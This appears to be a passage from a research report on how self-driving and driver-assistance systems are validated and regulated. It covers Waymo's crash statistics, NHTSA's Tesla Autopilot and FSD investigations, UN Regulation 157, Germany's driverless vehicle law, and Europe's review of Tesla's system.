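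Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The intervals below follow from the crash counts and treat the human figures as exact:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
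|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The injury figure for human drivers is uncertain because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction has also stayed large as the service grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles.

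Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar result by another method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports that companies must file with the American road safety regulator and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 0.32 times the human one (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

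Results for smaller categories were less clear. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That helps explain the low injury rate, but not why there were fewer crashes of all kinds.

Neither comparison settles the question of deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in only about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 on average, and the chance of seeing none would be

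e^(−1.1) ≈ 33%

Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to show a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Counts of fatal crashes also include some that a driverless car could do little to prevent. In August 2026, for example, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

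The record also combines many versions of Waymo's software. A new version could introduce a fault, as Airbus believes happened with its L104 update. Waymo therefore assesses each release before using it and does not rely on the mileage alone.

### Whether the standards have been validated

Experts agreed on these standards, but their agreement doesn't show that following them prevents crashes. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that strict enough development reduces the risk from software to an acceptable level. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good process could justify so much confidence in aircraft software, and the same doubt applies to car software. SOTIF and UL 4600 add a search for unknown hazards and monitoring after release, but a developer still has to judge when the search has gone far enough.

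Waymo's record is the best evidence so far that a developer can make a sound judgement about safety before release. The company uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, then checks that decision against crash data. The data support Waymo's process in the cities where it operates, but they don't separate the effect of the safety case from that of better sensors, detailed maps or the staff who advise the cars remotely.

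To test the standards themselves, researchers would have to compare companies that follow them to different degrees. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

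## Driver automation under US self-certification

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that a new model meets the federal safety standards, and they can then sell it without a regulator's approval. No US law requires them to follow ISO 26262, SOTIF or UL 4600.

### The 1966 law

Congress created this system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes the standards. The law requires each one to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so most of them describe a physical test with a pass mark. Under the braking standard, for example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. NHTSA buys a sample of cars after they go on sale and checks them against the standards.

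The law also covers defects, even in cars that meet every standard. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must tell NHTSA and the owners and repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the problem looks serious. It can order a recall, but it must then be ready to prove the defect in court, so most recalls follow negotiation.

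US carmakers certify their own cars, and only against existing standards. When Tesla began selling software that steers its cars, no standard covered automatic steering, so Tesla didn't have to certify that feature. Airbus, by contrast, needed approval for the whole A320, and the FAA first had to issue special conditions to fill the gaps in its rules. A gap in NHTSA's standards doesn't delay the sale of a car, and the agency may first learn of a hazard from crashes.

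### Toyota's electronic throttles

In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty police officer and three of his relatives. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals, but many drivers who reported sudden acceleration blamed the electronics. Toyota had replaced the cable between the pedal and the throttle with sensors and a computer, while the federal throttle standard dated from the early 1970s, when throttles were mechanical.

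NHTSA lacked the engineers to examine the software, so in 2010 it asked NASA for help. NASA's team analysed more than 280,000 lines of code from the Toyota Camry, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and inspected parts from cars whose owners had complained. In February 2011 it reported no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous cases of unintended acceleration at high speed. It did find that the car could mistake a particular combination of two faults in the pedal's sensors for a valid command. The team warned that its failure to find an electronic cause did not prove that none existed.

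The National Academies reviewed the case in a January 2012 report. Their committee thought NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly without NASA's help. It advised NHTSA to set up a standing panel of outside experts on software, electronics and human factors. It did not ask NHTSA to oversee software development as the FAA does, which would have fundamentally changed the agency's role.

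Some disputed NASA's result. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash after the plaintiffs' software expert testified that faults in the code could have caused it. Toyota then settled. A verdict is weaker evidence than a reproduced fault, but the case showed that experts still disagreed about the code years after the cars went on sale.

### Autopilot's first fatal crashes

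Tesla released Autopilot's automatic steering in October 2015 as an update to cars already on the road. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. It is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel.

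On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, found that the truck had been in view for at least ten seconds and that neither Brown nor the car had braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Tesla's guidance recommended the system for roads without crossing traffic, but the software also worked on other roads.

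In 2017 the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict driver automation to the conditions it is designed for and find a better way to measure drivers' attention than the force they apply to the wheel. Tesla did not adopt the restriction. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

NHTSA had also investigated the 2016 crash, and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by about 40% after Tesla installed automatic steering, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. The statistician Randy Whitfield obtained the data and showed in 2019 that mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. That group was small and possibly unrepresentative, so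 the increase doesn't prove that Autopilot caused crashes, but it undermined NHTSA's figure.

### What 956 crashes showed

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives the reason as a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024):

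| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded (another vehicle at fault, Autopilot irrelevant or not fully on, or cause unclear) | 377 | 15 |
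| Other | 37 | 0 |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds. At 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second, a car covers 155 metres in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

31 × 1.5 + 31² / (2 × 7) ≈ 115 metres

to stop. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. They had crashed despite satisfying Tesla's own checks on attention.

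The accidental cancellations resemble the mode confusion Sarter and Woods studied in pilots. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autopilot stopped steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases NHTSA examined in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later. Aviation regulators could have objected to such a design under their rule on crew error, but NHTSA had no similar standard and had to show that the design was a defect.

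It also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers' attention with few limits on use. When drivers adjusted the steering, rival systems allowed it and then resumed, while Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved.

### The recall and its effect

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models and tightened its checks on drivers' attention, both just after they engaged Autopilot and near traffic lights and other controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that made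 a firm turn of the wheel cancel cruise control as well as automatic steering, so that the driver would feel the car slow down.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the defect investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had already counted 20 crashes of updated cars, nine of them frontal. When it tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered, they began no earlier than before. The setting meant to prevent accidental cancellation was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also released updates to address skidding and some other crashes, but did not include them in the recall.

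Twenty crashes alone cannot show that the fix failed, because the crash rate depends on how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the fix.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also handle city streets, but Tesla classes it as Level 2 and the driver remains responsible. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA had three FSD inquiries open at once in March 2026, including one into Tesla's crash reporting.

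Another inquiry concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. In March 2026 NHTSA moved this inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until June 2024 and started work on an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA demanded the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

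The remaining inquiry concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, the car ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted on the problem there. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA's questions because staff still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to a filing NHTSA (2026) published.

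Some NHTSA investigations end without a recall. In April 2026 the agency closed one into a feature that lets owners summon a parked car. Electrek (2026) reports that there were 159 incidents and no injuries, and that six software updates satisfied the agency. In July NHTSA closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking because it saw little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

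Early reports can also be misleading. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using driver assistance (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Within a month, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Federal filings have since listed three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged, but redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn (Hill and Parkinson, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

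### Counting crashes without miles

Most of what NHTSA knows about such crashes comes from an order it issued in June 2021. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* says that 108 companies received it. They must report certain crashes if a Level 2 or driverless system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This window covers crashes in which the system switches off or the driver takes over at the last moment.

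NHTSA eased the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days rather than one to report serious crashes, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The revision also set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting minor driverless crashes and ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its reporting requirements for three more years.

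The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Suppose that one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 10. If the first company's cars drove a billion miles and the second's drove 50 million, the rates are

100 / 1,000 = 0.1 crashes per million miles

10 / 50 = 0.2 crashes per million miles

The company with ten times as many crashes has half the crash rate per mile. Even with mileage data, a fair comparison would need to account for the kinds of road the cars drove on.

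The crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla's cars mostly send crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes that police record. Many rivals have no automatic reporting and rely on customer complaints, so Tesla may learn of more crashes than they do. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also objects that companies can withhold the software version, the intended driving conditions and the description of the crash from the public.

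NHTSA has described its crash-reporting order as a way to detect defects early, not to rank companies. The order has served that purpose, since crash reports prompted the visibility investigation. The agency has also planned a permanent rule that might require companies to report fleet sizes and mileage, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

### Driverless services after the Cruise crash

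On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). California requires a permit for driverless cars, and on 24 October the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information.

The state had halted the cars in about three weeks, but the federal government had no permit to withdraw. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November. The federal penalties came a year later and were for the company's reporting, not the design of its cars. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because its first reports under the crash-reporting order had left out the dragging, and Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

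NHTSA still deals with driverless services mainly through recalls and investigations. In October 2026 it began considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). In November it opened an inquiry into a software fix meant to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to a news item beside CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

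### Cars without a steering wheel

Existing standards can block a vehicle with no manual controls because some of them assume that a driver uses pedals and mirrors. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got one in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets every standard that applies to it. It put the first few into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. One question in the audit, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety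 Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains no information.

NHTSA has begun rewriting the standards. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) counts eight new rulemakings in a year, including ones on brake pedals, wipers and mirrors. These would remove obstacles to driverless cars, but a rule on brake pedals doesn't test whether the software drives well. Congress has tried to go further. The House passed a bill on automated driving in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles and require developers to write a safety case.

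### Whether self-certification saves lives

Supporters of self-certification argue that requiring approval before sale would slow technology that prevents crashes. When NHTSA eased its rules in 2025, its chief counsel said companies would develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

Automatic emergency braking supports the case for self-certification. Carmakers sold it for well over a decade before NHTSA adopted a standard for it in 2024, and the agency expected that standard to save at least 360 lives a year. If an approval system had kept the feature off the market until then, many more people could have died. But emergency braking acts when a driver has failed to, while Autopilot can encourage the driver to stop paying attention. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied partial automation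 from BMW and Nissan in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes.

The case for Tesla's systems rests largely on the company's own figures. Its executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a person. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal disputed this in a letter that drew on a Reuters investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They objected that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which includes milder crashes. They also objected that Tesla compared its fairly new cars with the much older national fleet.

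NHTSA's 18% figure shows how much a mismatch of this kind can matter. If someone compared an average driver's airbag crashes with all the crashes that police record, that driver would appear

1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6

times safer than average. Towing is a narrower category, so the distortion in Tesla's comparison would be smaller. FSD may still be safer than a person driving alone, but these figures can't establish it.

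The argument from fast recalls is stronger. By mid-2024, Tesla had updated 1,917,593 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 94% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2025). No owner had to visit a garage. But finding the defect took much longer, since the recall came more than seven years after Brown's death. Fast updates can also spread a new fault to the whole fleet.

NHTSA still has no general method for judging a Level 2 driving system before sale, so the assurance lag for these systems, counted from October 2015, is already more than eleven years. In its July 2026 questions about FSD, the agency asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode.

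## Approval before sale in Europe and Germany's 2021 law

European authorities must approve a car model before its maker can sell it, under a system called type approval. If no rule covers a new driving feature, the maker must wait for one or apply for an exemption. In the United States, the maker can sell a car with the feature without doing either.

### How type approval works

A manufacturer applies for approval to a national authority, such as the KBA in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands. It submits design documents and a representative vehicle, which a testing organisation called a technical service puts through the required tests. If the vehicle passes, the authority approves the type and the manufacturer can start building it. The authority can check production at any time and normally does so every two years. It can withdraw the approval if the cars no longer match the approved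 type. The manufacturer also has to report design changes, and the authority decides whether they need more tests or a new approval.

Many of the technical rules are UN regulations under a 1958 agreement, which the United States has not joined. Countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals under it, so a manufacturer needs only one. RDW alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

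### The regulation on automated lane keeping

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It covers Level 3 systems, in which the car drives and the person behind the wheel can look away but has to take over when the car signals. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version also limited speed to 60 km/h, so in practice the systems could be used only in motorway traffic jams.

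The amended text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets out the handover in detail. If the system cannot continue, for instance because of roadworks or a failed sensor, it must tell the driver to take over and keep driving in the meantime. The warning has to intensify within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning unless something has failed severely. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the stop takes about

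16.7² / (2 × 4) ≈ 35 metres

on top of the 167 metres the car covers during a ten-second warning at constant speed.

The car must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over. It needs at least two separate signs from the past 30 seconds that the driver can take over, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must begin a handover. When the system switches off, no other function may carry on steering or holding the speed. Autopilot's cruise control stayed on after drivers accidentally cancelled the steering, but Regulation 157 does not apply to Autopilot, which is a Level 2 system.

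A data recorder records when and why the system switches on or off, along with handover requests, emergency manoeuvres and collisions. Each entry includes the software version and a timestamp accurate to a second. Investigators can therefore tell whether the person or the car was driving. The regulation doesn't require the recorder to keep what the sensors detected, so the entries alone would not explain a crash like the one in Tempe.

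Track and road tests can cover only some situations, so the authority also audits the manufacturer. The manufacturer must analyse hazards from faults and from the limits of its sensors and software, and show that the car adds no risk compared with manual driving. Assessors check this argument for selected hazards and simulate a fault in at least one unit, but they do not test several faults at once. The manufacturer must also show that it has a safety management system covering design, testing, suppliers and updates. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor crashes and report critical incidents to the authority.

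The audit resembles a safety case review and includes a minimum set of physical tests that simulation cannot replace. It depends heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence because the assessors see only samples.

In June 2022 the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amendment extending the regulation to speeds of up to 130 km/h and to lane changes, which took effect in January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic. To drive at 130 km/h, it must also detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, compared with 46 metres at 60 km/h.

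### Which cut-ins the car must avoid

A cut-in happens when a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. No driver can avoid every collision of this kind, so the regulation defines which ones the system must avoid. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

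where v is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs in order to lose its closing speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes act.

The time to collision is measured from the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres inside the lane. The rule applies only if that vehicle keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

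Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 24 km/h cuts in. The closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so the threshold is

10 / 12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.18 seconds

At that closing speed, 1.18 seconds is a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must avoid the collision if the gap is larger than that. If it is smaller, the system must still try to reduce the danger and may not simply switch itself off.

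### The competent and careful driver

Where no specific rule applies, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of the average driver, because average crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The regulation offers two optional models of such a driver. In the simpler one, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach their full force of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this driver needs about

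10 × (0.4 + 0.75) + 9.5 ≈ 21 metres

where the 9.5 metres are the distance the car closes while braking. The system's 11.8 metres are measured later in the manoeuvre. Adding the 7.2 metres that it closes in the 0.72 seconds beforehand gives 19 metres, so the rule asks for slightly more than the model driver could manage. The comparison is approximate because the two measurements start at slightly different points in the other car's movement.

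The second model driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. A manufacturer can use either model to sort situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. The regulation's drafters expected automated cars to avoid some collisions that a good driver could not.

These models describe reactions to a hazard that the driver has already seen, so they offer little help in judging how often a trained perception system may miss a vehicle altogether. The regulation adds only that a single perception error should not create a hazard, and leaves the manufacturer to explain how its design prevents that.

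UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for automated driving in general, which they planned to finish in June 2026. Its draft guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makes the competent and careful driver a general concept that manufacturers can apply in different ways, as long as they explain their choice. That suits city driving, where nobody could write a formula for every situation, but it could make manufacturers' safety arguments hard to compare.

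### Mercedes Drive Pilot

The KBA granted the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes' Drive Pilot. German buyers could order it from May 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. The system worked in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, and the driver could watch a film while it drove. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h, but only in Germany, the company told Carscoops.

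No reliable public figure shows how many buyers chose Drive Pilot. In January 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it too. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes this to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers, and Internet Info Agency (2026) adds weak demand. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes has moved its engineers to a future Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and to a driverless taxi. Meanwhile, it sells a Level 2 system.

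### Germany's law for driverless vehicles

Regulation 157 still needs a driver who can take over. In July 2021 Germany became one of the first countries to let vehicles without one into regular traffic, though only in approved areas. An operator needs three approvals:

1. The KBA issues an operating permit for the vehicle, after checking that it can handle the driving and stop safely by itself.
2. The state authority approves the area or route where the vehicle will run.
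3. The registration office registers the individual vehicle.

A person called the technical supervisor must be available while the vehicle is driving, but does not steer or watch the road continuously. If the vehicle cannot resolve a situation, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also shut the system down. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must put itself into a safe state.

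The owner is liable for damage even without being at fault, as with ordinary cars in Germany. The law caps this liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the usual amount. It also requires insurance that covers both the owner and the technical supervisor. The manufacturer can still be liable for a defective product.

An ordinance that took effect in July 2022 set out the details, including the technical tests, the supervisor's qualifications and a full inspection of each vehicle every 90 days. Approvals under the new rules started small, with Bosch and Mercedes announcing in November 2022 that the KBA had approved their driverless parking system for one garage at Stuttgart airport. The law also allows test permits, and in 2025 the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA was still running its automated vans in Hamburg with safety drivers.

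### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU adopted its own regulation, 2022/1426, in August 2022. It covers driverless vehicles in a fixed area or on a fixed route, as well as automated parking. As in Germany, the manufacturer gets approval for the vehicle's driving system, and local authorities decide where it may operate. The original version allowed only small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

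It suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. The target is nearly three times stricter than the average American driver's record at 25 mph. By the test-time formula, confirming it with 95% confidence would take

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need five and a half years. The authority therefore has to approve the vehicle on other evidence, such as audits, scenario tests and simulation, and the small series limits how many people are exposed if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

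### Tesla's system in Europe

Driver assistance has its own UN rule, Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, nearly nine years after Tesla released automatic steering. In the preamble, the UN refers to "filling an existing regulatory gap". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) still went beyond the rule. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to exceed even the amendments then being prepared.

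heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reports that RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 through an exemption for technology that has no common EU rules. Like the FAA's special conditions for the A320, the exemption let a regulator judge one product before general rules existed. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other countries could choose to recognise it.

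RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment, including over 3,000 hours of its own testing. It also checked Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. Drivers in test cars may pay closer attention than customers do, so the comparison could make the system look safer than it is. When RDW issued the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June, after questions in the Dutch parliament, it said the system was "at least as safe".

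RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". That is about 15 million miles. At the average American rate, drivers would have had 0.16 deaths over that distance, and the chance of none at all would be

e^(−0.16) ≈ 85%

The record therefore provides almost no evidence about deaths. It could provide more about injuries, but RDW did not explain which incidents it considers relevant. RDW did increase Tesla's reporting from once a year to once a month.

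EU-wide approval needs votes from 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the population. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities based on one national approval. In October a Reuters investigation found the safety evidence weaker than Tesla claimed, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

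Political support has nevertheless grown. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), and Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 countries, according to Prior (2026), *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France will also vote in favour. The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings and next meets on 15 December.

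Tesla has changed the product in the meantime. It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and in November RDW approved a reduction in how far the software may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. A car at 75 km/h has

(75 / 55)² ≈ 1.9

times as much energy to lose in a crash. The European Commission wants further safety changes before an EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. But RDW had originally approved the 50% margin, so its 18 months of testing did not settle the matter.

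### Whether approval first bought safety or delay

The UN's general rule for Level 3 lane keeping was in force before the first car approved under it went on sale, so the assurance lag was zero, whereas all the earlier cases in aviation and nuclear power had a lag. But the rule came early partly because it covered so little. Drive Pilot ran on few cars, in slow traffic and on the safest kind of road, where even a mediocre system would seldom have killed anyone, so its crash record can't show whether the approval process worked.

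The designs provide better evidence. Regulation 157 required reliable checks on the driver and a clean handover of control from the start. In the United States, NHTSA obtained tighter checks on Autopilot's drivers only after hundreds of crashes. Requiring approval before sale probably prevented some crashes of this kind, though nobody can count them.

How much harm a delay does depends on the technology. Waymo's cars have had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a European fleet could match that, each 50 million miles it did not drive would mean about 155 extra injury crashes. No such benefit has been proven for driver assistance. Delaying Tesla's system by five years may therefore have done little harm, while delaying a good driverless taxi could do a great deal.

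Companies' own decisions contributed to the delay, along with approval rules. Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot in the United States as well, citing commercial reasons. Germany opened its roads to driverless vehicles in 2021, but it could not make companies build them, and Waymo chose to expand in American cities first. Still, the limits on speed, area and vehicle numbers made the European market less attractive and made it slower for companies to accumulate the mileage that regulators would need to see before relaxing those limits.

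## What the nine cases have in common and where they differ

In the table below, an asterisk marks a date or lag that depends on a judgement about what to count.

| Technology | First service | Main stopgap | First general method | Lag in years | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer flight controls (A320) | 1988 | Special conditions for one aircraft type | 2024* | At most 36* | Committee work |
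| Separately written programs | 1988* | Credit as extra protection, with no number attached | None | 38 so far* | Nothing yet |
| Flight deck automation | Early 1980s | Evaluators' judgement and crew procedures | 2007 in Europe, 2013 in the US | About 25 and 30 | Accidents |
| New programming methods for aircraft | After 1992* | Agreements for each project | 2011 | At most 19* | Industry demand and committee work |
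| Reactor shutdown software in Canada | 1990 | Provisional licence with no software changes | 1995 | 5* | A regulator's objections |
| Digital reactor protection in the US | 1970s* | Case-by-case review and diverse backups | Not before 1997* | At least 17* | Industry demand |
| Learned perception in cars | 2020* | Limited areas and companies' own safety cases | 2024, provisional* | 4, or still open* | Committee work |
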